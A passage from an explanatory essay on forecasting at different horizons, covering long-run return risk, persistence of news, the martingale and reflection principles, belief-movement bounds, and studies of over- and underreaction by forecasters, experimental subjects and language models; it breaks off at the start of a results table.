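where μ is the unknown mean. For ten years this is 10 × 16² + 10² × 2² = 2,960, instead of 2,560. The standard deviation rises from 50.6 to 54.4 points, and the chance of a loss rises from 16% to 18%. For one year the variance goes from 256 to 260, and the chance of a loss stays at 38%. Over thirty years the chance of a loss almost doubles, from 4% to 8%.

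Uncertainty about the average return matters more over long periods because the error repeats every year. Good and bad luck in different years partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of time. If the true average is 3% rather than 5%, the fund falls short by another 2 points each year, and these shortfalls don't cancel.

An uncertainty of 2 points is modest. The standard error of a mean estimated from *T* years of returns is σ/√*T*, so it takes 64 years of data to get down to 2 points. More frequent data don't help, because the average log return over a period depends only on the first and last prices. *Long-Run Stock Return Distributions* (Dzemski, Farago and colleagues, 2025) notes that 120 years of data contain 1,440 monthly returns but only four separate thirty-year returns, and that compounding the monthly returns also compounds the estimation error. Its estimate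 of the median thirty-year return on US stocks, after inflation, is 597%, with a 90% confidence interval from 192% to 1,566%. An assistant that gives the employee a single thirty-year figure leaves out this wide uncertainty.

Pastor and Stambaugh also looked at 33 quarterly surveys from 2002 to 2010, in which chief financial officers gave ranges for the stock market's return over the next year and for its average yearly return over the next ten. If returns were independent and their mean were known, the one-year spread should be √10, or about 3.2, times the ten-year spread, but the ratio averaged only 1.54. Pastor and Stambaugh infer that the executives considered stocks riskier in the long run. But in the simple fund model, a ratio of 1.54 would require the executives to be uncertain about the mean by about 12 percentage points, which is hard to believe. They may also have made their one-year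 ranges too narrow, or paid too little attention to the difference between one year and ten.

### What the fund calculation leaves out

Volatility changes over time. When it is twice its usual level, the chance of losing money next month rises only from 46% to 48%, but the chance of losing more than 10% rises from about 1% to 12%. Both chances are lower in calm times. The ten-year figures change much less because calm and turbulent periods average out.

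Stock markets also crash more often than a bell curve implies. Suppose each month carries a 1% chance of a 22% fall, with the overall mean and standard deviation unchanged. Large monthly losses become more likely, but the chance of *any* loss in a month drops from 46% to 44%, because the other months must be slightly better to keep the mean the same. The chance of a loss over ten years stays at about 16%. *Long-Horizon Returns* (2017) found in simulations with US data that log returns approach a bell curve as the horizon grows from one year to thirty. If the crashes are instead added to the original returns, lowering the mean, the chance of a loss rises at every horizon.

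If prices rise by a steady 2% a year, the chance that the employee's savings will buy less in ten years than they do today is 28%, compared with 16% without inflation. Over thirty years, the chance with inflation is 15%. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022) estimated the thirty-year figure at 12% from the history of 39 developed countries, so the fund's assumptions are roughly in line with that history.

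Mean reversion, the tendency of poor returns to be followed by better ones, narrows the long-run range and lowers the ten-year chance of a loss. How much this helps an investor is disputed. Pastor and Stambaugh used 206 years of US data and estimated a 76% probability that the true variance per year is lower over thirty years than over one. They still concluded that investors should state wider long-run ranges, because investors don't know the true mean or how it will change. With that uncertainty included, the variance per year is at least 1.3 times as high over fifty years as over one.

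Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, reach the opposite conclusion by adding the assumption that investors never expect stocks to return less than safe assets. This rules out the lowest values of the mean, and mean reversion then outweighs the remaining uncertainty. The employee's chance of a loss would be 19% if the ten-year variance were 30% above the independent case, and 12% if it were 30% below. An assistant can cover both by answering "between 10% and 20%".

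## How far a piece of news should move each prediction

The employer reports that orders last quarter were 10% below normal. An assistant that has given the employee a consistent set of predictions may have to revise all of them, but by different amounts. How far each should move depends mainly on how long the shortfall will last.

### Passing news and lasting news

*Persistence*, or *r*, is the share of today's departure from normal that a forecaster expects to remain one period later. If orders are 10% below normal today and *r* is 0.6, the assistant should expect them to be 6% below normal next quarter and 3.6% below the quarter after that. The expected departure is multiplied by *r* each period, so a surprise of size 1 moves the prediction *h* periods ahead by *r*^*h*. Five quarters ahead, *r*^*h* is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so the assistant should expect orders to be only about 0.8% below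 normal.

A forecaster who believes that *r* is 0.85 expects a shortfall of 8.5% next quarter instead of 6%, which is a modest mistake. Five quarters ahead, it expects 4.4% instead of 0.8%, which is nearly six times too large, and ten quarters ahead its prediction is more than thirty times too large. Misjudging persistence therefore causes the largest relative errors in the predictions that take longest to check. This mistake may be common, since *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) found that economic forecasts in 89 countries underreact at horizons of up to a year and overreact from two years on.

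If a fund's returns are independent, its price has no normal level to return to, so a fall in the price lasts. If a fund with an expected return of 6.5% a year loses 5% in January 2027, its expected return for the calendar year drops to 0.6%, because the loss is part of that year. Its expected return over the twelve months from 1 February is still 6.5%. An assistant that also lowers the second figure is treating a past loss as a sign of further losses, and it needs a reason for that.

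Often nobody can tell at first whether news is lasting. The missing orders may have come from a customer who is waiting a few months, or from one who has gone to a competitor for good. If the two are equally likely, the assistant should average their effects, which gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *r*^*h*.

With *r* = 0.6 for the passing case, the advisor should expect orders to be 8% below normal next quarter and 5.4% below in five quarters. Orders in five quarters will be down by either 10% or about 1%, but a prediction of 5.4% has the smallest expected squared error. No single persistence value gives both predictions. A value of 0.8 gives 8% for next quarter, but it gives 3.3% in five quarters and almost nothing in five years, when the correct average is still 5%.

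The assistant can use past surprises to estimate how much of a new one will last. Suppose each surprise is the sum of a lasting part with a standard deviation of 3 points and an unrelated passing part with a standard deviation of 6, and both follow bell curves. The best estimate of the lasting part is then 3²/(3² + 6²), or 20%, of the surprise. The assistant should therefore treat 2 points of the 10% shortfall as lasting and 8 as passing. If orders are still 10% down next quarter, it should raise its estimate of the lasting part. *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2025) found that professional forecasters' revisions fit a model of this kind, in which the forecasters can't observe the trend and the cycle separately.

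Even a brief rise in the risk of an event affects the chance that it will happen by any later deadline. Suppose an assistant gives a user a 10% chance of being laid off within three months, 30% within a year and 50% within three years. News then doubles the risk for the first three months but leaves the risk in each later quarter unchanged. The user's chance of keeping the job through the first three months falls from 90% to 80%, and the chance of keeping it to each later deadline falls in the same proportion. The new predictions are therefore 20%, 38% and 56%. If the assistant raised only the first prediction, it would imply that the risk after the first three months had fallen. That could be right if the news affected only the timing, for example if the board had moved a vote from the sixth month to the third.

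### News that moves the long run more

Some news barely changes a prediction for next month but greatly changes one for ten years ahead. The simplest case is news about a growth rate. If the assistant learns that the employer's sales will grow by one percentage point a year more than it thought, it should raise its sales prediction by about 1% for next year and about 10% for ten years ahead. Likewise, raising the fund's expected return from 6.5% to 7% a year adds half a point to the predicted one-year return but 9 points to the ten-year total.

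A law that takes effect later may not change near-term predictions. Suppose a new law ends a subsidy to the employer in January 2028, raising the chance of layoffs in 2028 or 2029, given none before, from 29% to 40%. The assistant's first two answers stay at 10% and 30%, and the third rises from 50% to 58%. If managers are likely to cut jobs before the subsidy ends, the one-year answer should rise too.

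New technology also takes time to spread. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) cites a projection by Arnon that AI will add 1.5% to GDP by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. A forecaster who had expected no effect and then accepted this projection would raise their 2075 prediction more than twice as much as their 2035 prediction.

| Kind of news (a surprise of size 1) | Effect one period ahead | Five periods | Ten periods |
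|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, persistence 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Passing, persistence 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Equally likely to be lasting or passing (0.6) | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Lasting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth higher by 1 in every period | 1 | 5 | 10 |

There is no general rule that long-term predictions should move less than short-term ones, so the assistant has to work out which row the news belongs to.

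### Why revisions should average zero

Whatever the news turns out to be, a forecaster's revisions to a prediction about a fixed target should average zero in advance. This is the *martingale property*, and it follows from the *law of iterated expectations*, which says that averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once. Let *X* be 1 if the company announces layoffs in 2027 and 0 if it doesn't, and let *I*ₜ be everything the forecaster knows at time *t*. Its prediction is *p*ₜ = E[*X* | *I*ₜ]. If it forgets nothing, what it knows later includes what it knows now, so

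E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | *I*ₜ] = E[ E[*X* | *I*ₜ₊₁] | *I*ₜ ] = E[*X* | *I*ₜ] = *p*ₜ.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that a rational forecaster who expected its estimate to rise would already have raised it.

The property is about the average revision, so the most likely revision can still be downwards. There was a 90% chance of a quiet first quarter, which lowered the prediction from 30% to 22%, and a 10% chance of an announcement, which would have raised it to 100%. The average prediction after the first quarter is therefore 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 22.2% = 30%. An assistant can correctly lower its forecast a little every quiet week, because the small chance of a large rise balances the frequent small falls.

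The derivation also works when *X* is an amount, such as the fund's return for 2027, as long as the prediction is an expected value. A median can change in a predictable direction. If there is a 40% chance of losing a $10 million contract, the median loss today is zero. Once the decision is known, the median will be either zero or $10 million, so its expected value today is $4 million. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends the property to successive forecasts of a whole distribution and shows how to test it using only the revisions.

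Prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, nearly have this property. *CruxBench* (2026) studied 2,088 cases in which a smaller question relevant to one traded on the prediction market Polymarket was settled, and compared the market's price before and after. When it grouped the cases by the earlier price, the average later price in every group was within one percentage point of the earlier one. But most prices moved little, and the earlier prices accounted for 96% of the variation in the later ones, so this is not a demanding test of how prices respond to big news.

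### The reflection principle and its exceptions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related requirement, the *reflection principle*, in 1984. Under this principle, a person's current probability for an event, supposing that their probability at some later time will be *x*, should be *x*. It follows that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each.

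*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. The forecaster's own written procedures guarantee that the morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. People who have to decide in the evening use the evening forecast as their best guess at the morning one, so their guess is certain to be too high.

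The original argument for the principle was a Dutch book argument. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of layoffs at 30% today and is certain to put it at 20% next month. It would pay $30 now for a ticket that pays $100 if layoffs happen, then sell the ticket next month for $20. It would lose $10 whether or not the layoffs happen.

The argument also works when the later prediction is uncertain. Say the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that its prediction will be 50% next month, but that this would be an overreaction and the right figure would then be 30%. An opponent offers these trades, and the assistant considers each of them fair when it is made:

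- Today the opponent buys the $100 ticket for $30, with a full refund if next month's prediction is anything other than 50%.
- Also today, the opponent agrees to pay $12 if the prediction becomes 50%, and to receive $8 if it doesn't.
- If the prediction does become 50%, the opponent sells the ticket back for $50.

The assistant loses $8 whether or not the prediction becomes 50%. If it does, the opponent makes $20 on the ticket and pays $12, for a profit of $8. If it doesn't, the ticket is refunded and the opponent receives $8.

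But the principle shouldn't be followed in every case. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. One is expected irrationality. Someone about to take a drug that will make them 99% sure they can fly shouldn't start believing it now. Another is expected forgetting. Someone eating spaghetti tonight may know that in a year they will remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten, but they shouldn't now put the chance that they are eating it tonight at 10%.

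Briggs concludes that the principle applies only to people who are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Others should subtract the error they expect. If the assistant expects a future answer of 50% to be 20 points too high, it should treat that answer as a 30% chance, as it did in the bets. In Briggs's view, the sure loss is then a sign that the assistant doubts its future judgment, not that its present beliefs are incoherent.

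Van Fraassen defends the principle without the exceptions and without relying on bets. In his view, what a drugged person asserts may not count as their opinion, and someone who foresees a bias should resolve to resist it. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that some philosophers fault the betting arguments themselves for seeming to support an implausible principle. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test that Briggs uses to separate the good betting arguments from the bad. All sides can accept that a forecaster who expects to learn more and reason well shouldn't foresee the average direction of its own revisions, so the dispute has limited importance for an assistant.

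An assistant whose conversations share no memory can routinely expect to forget what it learns. If the employee pastes in a confidential memo about cost cuts, the assistant might raise the chance of layoffs from 30% to 45%. In a new conversation without the memo, it will probably say 30% again. The assistant can foresee this drop, but it shouldn't lower the 45% because of it. The employee should paste the memo in again, or at least not mistake the lower estimate for good news.

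### When to depart from last month's answer

An assistant has reason to change last month's answer if there has been news since, if time has passed without an event that could have happened, or if it discovers that the answer was a mistake. For example, if it added twelve monthly risks of 6% when it should have compounded them, it should give the corrected number at once, even though the estimate drops from 72% to 52% without any news. Keeping the old figure for the sake of consistency would give the employee a second wrong answer.

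A revision is a fault if the assistant could have foreseen it and made it earlier. For example, an assistant that now believes the chance of layoffs is 45% might move its answer from 30% to 35% and then to 40% to look steady, already knowing that the next answer will be higher. An assistant can also overreact to headlines. If it says 45% but expects to lower the figure once the bad press dies down, 45% is too high now. It may reasonably say that the figure will *probably* fall if nothing happens, provided that the possible rise is large enough to balance the likely fall.

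To apply the rule, the assistant needs to know what its old answer was based on. If the employee pastes an old answer into a new conversation, it is useful evidence if it drew on facts the assistant no longer has, but hardly useful if it came from the same public information the assistant has now. When the assistant changes its prediction, it can say whether the cause is news, elapsed time or a correction. The martingale property also lets developers use a forecaster's later predictions as training targets for its earlier ones, without waiting for the outcome.

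### How much a forecast should move in total

The martingale property also limits how much a forecast should move. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures the *movement* of a probability *p* as the sum of its squared changes, and its *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The paper proves that if a forecaster updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

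The proof takes one line of algebra. If the prediction goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

At the time of the first prediction, 2*p* − 1 is known and the expected value of *q* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. Every later step also averages zero, and so does the sum of the steps.

The first quarter of 2027 illustrates the identity. The prediction starts at 30% and rises by 70 points with probability 0.1 or falls by 7.8 points with probability 0.9, so expected movement is 0.1 × 0.70² + 0.9 × 0.078², or 0.054. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and drops to zero if layoffs happen or to 0.173 if they don't, which averages 0.156. The expected fall in uncertainty is therefore also 0.054.

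No uncertainty is left once the outcome is known, so a question's expected total movement equals its initial uncertainty. For a question that starts at 30%, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whether it runs for twelve weeks or ten years. If information arrives evenly, each week accounts for an equal share of this movement, and the typical weekly move is the square root of that share. For a twelve-week question, the typical weekly move is √(0.21/12), or about 13 percentage points.

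| Starting probability | Typical weekly move, twelve-week question | One-year question | Ten-year question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 30% | 13 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 14 points | 7 points | 2 points |

For a question that starts at 30%, a 10-point move in a week is therefore unremarkable if the question runs for twelve weeks, but five times the typical size if it runs for ten years. If the assistant's ten-year forecast moved by 10 points every week, it would use up the decade's expected movement in 21 weeks.

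Information about layoffs rarely arrives evenly. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win unless they make a gaffe, so the forecast rises slightly each day and drops sharply if the gaffe comes. A layoff forecast does the opposite, falling slightly each week and jumping if layoffs are announced. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company announces them within a year, with the same risk every week and no warning. In a typical week the forecast should fall by about half a point, far less than the 6 points in the table. If the year passes without layoffs, total movement is only about 0.002. If layoffs come, the jump to 100% brings total movement to about 0.7 on average. Weighted by probability, the two cases average 0.21, although no single year comes close to that figure.

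If a prediction depends entirely on one board vote, all of its movement should come with news about that vote. If most of the evidence on a ten-year question will arrive in the final years, even 2 points of movement a week is too much at the start. Before treating a large move as an overreaction, the assistant or its user should check whether that week brought an unusually large share of the information.

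A single question can't prove much about the forecaster, because 0.21 is only an average. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, a correct forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.5. To exceed 2.5 within a year, the forecast would have to swing by 22 points every week. Testing for smaller excesses takes many questions. A forecaster can also satisfy the identity and still be at fault. If it always goes from 50% to 75%, its revisions are foreseeable, but its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both 0.0625.

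Random variation between an assistant's answers adds movement unrelated to news. If repeated answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 5 points, comparing one answer a week adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the measured movement each week. News should contribute about 0.004 a week on a one-year question that starts at 30%, and only 0.0004 on a ten-year one, so almost all the measured movement on the longer question would be noise. Akke and colleagues correct for this effect, which can make a perfectly rational forecaster appear to overreact. Averaging 25 answers each week would cut the added movement to 0.0002. The employee asks only once, so nothing reduces the noise in the answer they get, and they may mistake it for a response to news.

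For amounts, variance replaces *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected squared movement of an expected value equals the expected fall in the amount's variance. The fund's log return for a calendar year has a standard deviation of 16 points, so its variance is 256. Spread over twelve months, that variance allows a typical monthly move of √(256/12), or 4.6 points, in the prediction for that year. The prediction for the *average* yearly log return over ten years should typically move by only about 0.46 points a month, if the fund's true mean is known. Unlike with a probability, the uncertainty of an expected return can't be worked out from the number alone, so if an assistant gives the employee a return without a range, no one can judge whether its next revision is too large.

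## How people and language models react to news at different horizons

When forecasters overreact to news, outcomes tend to fall below predictions they have just raised and above predictions they have just lowered. Economists look for this pattern across many revisions, which lets them measure overreaction without knowing what the right revisions would have been.

### The slope of errors on revisions

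Let *F*ₜ₋₁ and *F*ₜ be a forecaster's previous and latest predictions of a fixed target *X*. The test fits a straight line to many such cases:

*X* − *F*ₜ = *a* + *b*(*F*ₜ − *F*ₜ₋₁) + remaining error.

The left-hand side is the error in the latest prediction, and the bracket is the revision. The forecaster already knows the revision when it gives the latest prediction, so the revision shouldn't help predict the error, and *b* should be zero. A negative *b* means overreaction, and a positive *b* means underreaction.

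Suppose bad news warrants lowering the employer's predicted profit by $4 million. If an assistant lowers it by $5 million, profit will on average come in $1 million above the new prediction, so the slope *b* is 1/(−5), or −0.2. If the assistant lowers it by $3.2 million, profit will on average come in $0.8 million below the new prediction, so *b* is (−0.8)/(−3.2), or 0.25. In general, if a forecaster revises by *k* times the warranted amount, *b* is 1/*k* − 1.

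### How errors and predictions should change with the horizon

The slope compares two predictions at a time. *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* (Patton and Timmermann, 2011) derives tests that use a whole series of predictions about the same target. Because the forecaster knows less at longer horizons, the average squared error should grow with the horizon, or at least not shrink, and the predictions should vary less from case to case.

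For good forecasts, the two quantities add up to a constant, the variance of the outcome. Suppose an assistant predicts whether each of many companies will have layoffs in 2027, and 30% of them will. The variance of the outcome is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| When the assistant predicts | Its predictions | Variance of the predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before the deadline | 30% for every company | 0 | 0.21 |
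| One year before | 10% for half of them, 50% for the other half | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| At the deadline | 0% or 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

If the assistant's three-year predictions varied more between companies than its one-year predictions, it would be treating information as more useful for the distant date than for the near one.

The comparison works only if the target's behavior stays the same over time. Patton and Timmermann give the example of US economic growth, which became much steadier around 1984. A forecast made in 1982 for 1983 could easily have a larger error than one made in 1982 for 1985, even if the forecaster did nothing wrong.

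A set of predictions can fail these tests even if they all come from one model. In Patton and Timmermann's example, a quantity mostly repeats its value from two quarters ago, but the forecaster looks only at the latest quarter. The forecaster's average squared error is 75% of the quantity's variance one quarter ahead, but only 64% two quarters ahead. The predictions are coherent, but the smaller error at the longer horizon shows that the model is wrong.

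The tests also work without outcomes, so a developer doesn't have to wait ten years to test a ten-year prediction. A good prediction is an unbiased guess at later predictions of the same outcome, so a later prediction can stand in for the outcome. A developer could test an assistant's predictions for 2036 against the ones it makes for 2036 a year later. But this checks only whether the predictions are consistent with each other, so an assistant could pass even if its predictions had nothing to do with the real world.

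Patton and Timmermann applied their tests to US Federal Reserve staff forecasts from 1981 to 2000, for the current quarter and up to five quarters ahead. The forecasts of growth and of two measures of inflation each failed at least one test. For one of the inflation measures, the forecasts varied more at longer horizons than at shorter ones. The more common test, which checks each horizon separately, often detected no problem. One possible explanation for the failures is that central bank staff often assume a path for interest rates that they don't expect.

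### Random noise can look like overreaction

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and this randomness alone produces a negative slope. If an answer happens to be too high, the revision is also too high, and the outcome is likely to fall below the answer.

Suppose the assistant responds to news correctly, but each answer also contains a random error with variance ν. Let *V* be the variance of the revisions that news alone would cause. The slope is then

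*b* = −ν / (*V* + 2ν).

The table applies this to a probability that starts at 30%, with random errors of about 5 percentage points and information that arrives evenly.

| Question, asked weekly | Slope with one answer a week | Slope with the average of 25 answers a week |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-week deadline | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| One-year deadline | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| Ten-year deadline | −0.46 | −0.17 |

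This assistant never overreacts to news, but noise makes it appear to. The effect is larger at long horizons because a week's news about a distant date is small compared with the noise. If the assistant did revise its ten-year prediction by 25% too much, the slope from single answers would be −0.47 instead of −0.46, a difference the test could hardly detect.

Averaging many answers helps, though at ten years even 25 are too few. There is a cheaper method that needs only two independent answers on each date, A and B. The developer calculates one revision from the A answers and another from the B answers, and measures the error with the latest B answer. The corrected slope is

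*b* = Cov(error B, revision A) / Cov(revision B, revision A),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. The noise in A has nothing to do with the noise in B, so it drops out of both covariances. Statisticians call revision A an *instrument*. For the assistant that overreacts by 25%, this method gives the right slope, −0.2, if there are enough questions. It can't remove errors that both answers share, such as the effect of a leading phrase that appeared in the question only in the second week.

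Another of Patton and Timmermann's tests checks whether the variance of forecast revisions is at most twice their covariance with the outcome. It detects noise well because noise raises the variance but not the covariance. In simulations with equally noisy forecasts at every horizon, it detected the problem in about 70% to 99% of samples, while comparing squared errors across horizons rarely did. The test is much less sensitive to overreaction, since a forecaster without noise would fail only by revising more than twice as much as warranted.

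Noise is still a fault from the employee's point of view. But a developer needs to know whether the problem is noise or overreaction, because averaging answers fixes noise, while fixing overreaction requires giving the news less weight.

### Professional forecasters in 89 countries

Halperin and Mazlish ran the error-on-revision test on surveys of forecasters at banks, consultancies and other firms. The forecasters predict growth, inflation, consumption and investment for the current year and each of the next five, as well as their averages over years six to ten. The longest series begin in 1989. To make countries comparable, they measured each variable in standard deviations from the norm for that country and horizon. They also included the previous forecast in the regression to see whether unusually high forecasts tended to be too high.

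| Years ahead | Slope on the revision | Slope on the previous forecast | Reduction in squared error after correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.16 | −0.06 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 11% |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 18% |
| 3 | −0.06 | −0.14 | 16% |
| 4 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 16% |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.17 | 16% |
| 6 to 10 (average) | −0.21 | −0.44 | 22% |

Forecasters underreacted to news when predicting the current year and overreacted when predicting two or more years ahead. At one year ahead, their average under- or overreaction was not distinguishable from zero. Overreaction was more than twice as large at six to ten years as at five. When forecasters raised their six-to-ten-year forecast by one standard deviation, the outcome was on average 0.21 standard deviations below the new forecast.

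The slopes on the previous forecast are negative at every horizon, so high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low. This held even for current-year forecasts, which forecasters revised too little. So they could start from a forecast that was too extreme and still react too weakly to the next piece of news.

For the last column, Halperin and Mazlish estimated the slopes from past surveys and used them to correct the next forecasts. The correction helped much more at long horizons. The pattern also held when they analyzed rich and emerging economies separately, and when they excluded forecasts that spanned the 2008 financial crisis.

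The main limitation is that the data contain only the average forecast in each survey, which can underreact even if no individual forecaster does. Suppose news that warrants a 4-point revision reaches half of the forecasters this quarter and the other half next quarter. Each forecaster revises by the full 4 points on hearing it, but the average moves by 2 points each quarter. The underreaction in the current year may therefore only reflect how news spreads. Slow spreading makes the slope more positive, so it can't by itself explain the negative slopes at longer horizons.

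Noise could explain some of them. Halperin and Mazlish address this by showing that forecasters don't disagree more at long horizons, and that squared errors are not noticeably larger there. But constant noise can also produce the pattern if there is less real news about distant years, as the assistant's slopes of −0.11, −0.28 and −0.46 showed. Averaging over many forecasters removes much of their individual noise, which weakens this explanation, but these two checks don't rule it out. The success of the corrections doesn't rule it out either, because pulling a noisy forecast back towards its usual level also makes it more accurate.

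### An experiment in which the right answer is known

Surveys can't show what forecasters knew or what they should have predicted. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems in *Overreaction in Expectations* by having people forecast computer-generated numbers. Each participant saw 40 past values of a random series and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, seeing one new value each round. The series had a long-run average of zero and a randomly assigned persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts.

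In the main experiment, 207 people recruited online predicted the next two values. Later experiments asked for predictions five and ten periods ahead. To measure overreaction, Afrouzi and colleagues estimated how strongly forecasts depended on the latest value, which gives the persistence participants seemed to assume. Noise in the forecasts doesn't bias this measure, because the computer, not the forecaster, generates the latest value.

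| True persistence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence implied by next-period forecasts | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

People overreacted most when the latest value was least useful for predicting the next one. With a persistence of zero, the latest value was no help at all, yet participants expected 45% of any departure from average to remain. Students of computer science and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made similar mistakes, and telling them what kind of process generated the numbers didn't help.

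Overreaction was also stronger at longer horizons, which is a clue to its cause. If people thought that the persistence was 0.85 instead of 0.6, their error would eventually fade as the horizon lengthened, because even 0.85 shrinks towards zero when repeatedly multiplied by itself. An earlier version of the study, *Overreaction and Working Memory* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), points out that the error keeps growing with the horizon if people instead let the latest value change their idea of what is normal.

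In the earlier example, orders are 10% below normal and the true persistence is 0.6. One assistant assumes a persistence of 0.85. Another uses the right persistence but treats 62.5% of the shortfall as permanent. Both make the same prediction for the next quarter.

| Predicted shortfall in orders | Next quarter | In five quarters | In ten quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 6.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
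| Persistence too high | 8.5% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Idea of normal shifted | 8.5% | 6.5% | 6.3% |

The participants' long-range forecasts fit the last row better. Afrouzi and colleagues calculated the persistence per period that these forecasts implied and found that it rose with the horizon. If participants had assumed a fixed but mistaken persistence, the figure would have been the same at every horizon. The researchers' explanation is that the latest value comes to mind easily, while recalling older ones takes effort.

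Two further treatments support this. In one, the screen showed a red line at the long-run average. In the other, participants had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Both removed about two-thirds of the tendency for next-period forecasts to be too high after a high value. The red line worked equally well for forecasts two periods ahead, but the click had a weaker effect there, which could have been chance. For an advisor, the natural equivalent is to look up the employer's usual level of orders before answering.

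Unlike the surveys, the experiment found overreaction even one period ahead. This may be because all the participants saw each new value exactly and immediately, whereas professional forecasters have to infer the state of the economy from incomplete data. Afrouzi and colleagues show that adding such imprecise information to their model can produce underreaction.

### Weak news and strong news

Another possible reason for the difference between horizons is that news about distant dates is usually weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) tested how people respond to evidence of different strengths. A computer chose one of two decks with equal probability, and participants, who knew the mix of suits in each deck, saw one card from the chosen deck. If diamonds made up 55% of the first deck and 45% of the second,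 seeing a diamond should raise the probability of the first deck from 50% to 55%.

The 500 participants in the analysis saw evidence of 16 different strengths. They adjusted their estimates too much when the correct answer was below about 64% and too little when it was above. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test made smaller mistakes in both directions.

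Augenblick and colleagues measure the strength of evidence by *S*, the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the evidence is if a claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. In their data, people perceived this strength as about 0.88 × *S*^0.76. By this formula, a card that should raise the probability from 50% to 55% raises it to 56.5%, and one that should raise it from 50% to 90% raises it to only 83%.

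If the same formula applied to an employee who puts the chance of layoffs at 30%, a vague rumour that should raise that estimate to 34% would raise it to about 35%. A leaked memo that should raise it from 30% to 79% would raise it to only 68%. The error from one rumour is small, but these errors could add up because the employee may hear a rumour every week and see a memo only once.

To check whether this happens when more money is at stake, Augenblick and colleagues studied options on the S&P 500 share index and a sports prediction market with over 20,000 events. They couldn't observe how strong each day's news was, so they used the time left until the outcome as a proxy. Today's news is weak evidence about the index's level in three months but strong evidence about its level tomorrow.

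They then compared how much the probabilities implied by prices moved with how much uncertainty fell. The two should be equal on average. Movement was too large far from the outcome and too small or about right near it. For the options, the change came about two weeks before they expired. Random fluctuations in prices could account for some of the extra movement at long horizons, but they would also add movement near the outcome, so they can't explain why there was too little there. Option prices also reflect how investors feel about risk, so they are an imperfect measure of what investors believe.

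### Does weak news explain the effect of the horizon?

Halperin and Mazlish suggest this explanation for their results but don't test it, because their surveys contain no measure of how informative the news was. The surveys also include forecasts up to ten years ahead, while the options results concern weeks and months.

The experiment with random series gives a more direct test. In a series with persistence *r*, the latest value predicts the value *h* periods ahead with a weight of *r*^*h*. A persistence of 0.8 at five periods gives 0.33, and a persistence of 0.6 at two periods gives 0.36, so the latest value is about equally informative in both cases. *Overreaction and Working Memory* reports that settings with similar values of *r*^*h* showed the same amount of bias. The bias therefore depended on how informative the latest value was about the target date, regardless of how far away that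 date was.

This fits the weak-news explanation but doesn't prove it, because a shifted idea of normal leads to the same prediction. The result for a persistence of 1 fits less well. The latest value was then the best possible guide to the future, and under the weak-news explanation people should have underreacted to such strong evidence. Their implied persistence was 0.99, which is almost exactly right.

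Strong news about a distant date would separate the two explanations better. Suppose parliament passes a law that ends a subsidy to the employer in 2030. If people overreact because news is weak, they should underreact to this law, even though its effect is years away. If they overreact because recent events change their idea of normal, they may overreact to it. None of the studies above includes a case like this, so weak news is a plausible but not established cause of the horizon pattern.

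### Language models on the same forecasting task

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave the random-series task to six language models. They showed each model a chart of 40 past values, asked for two forecasts, added the next value and repeated this for five rounds. They used 100 series for each of the same six levels of persistence.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are several generations old. In the study's classification, the large models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their smaller counterparts were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

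| | One period ahead | Five periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
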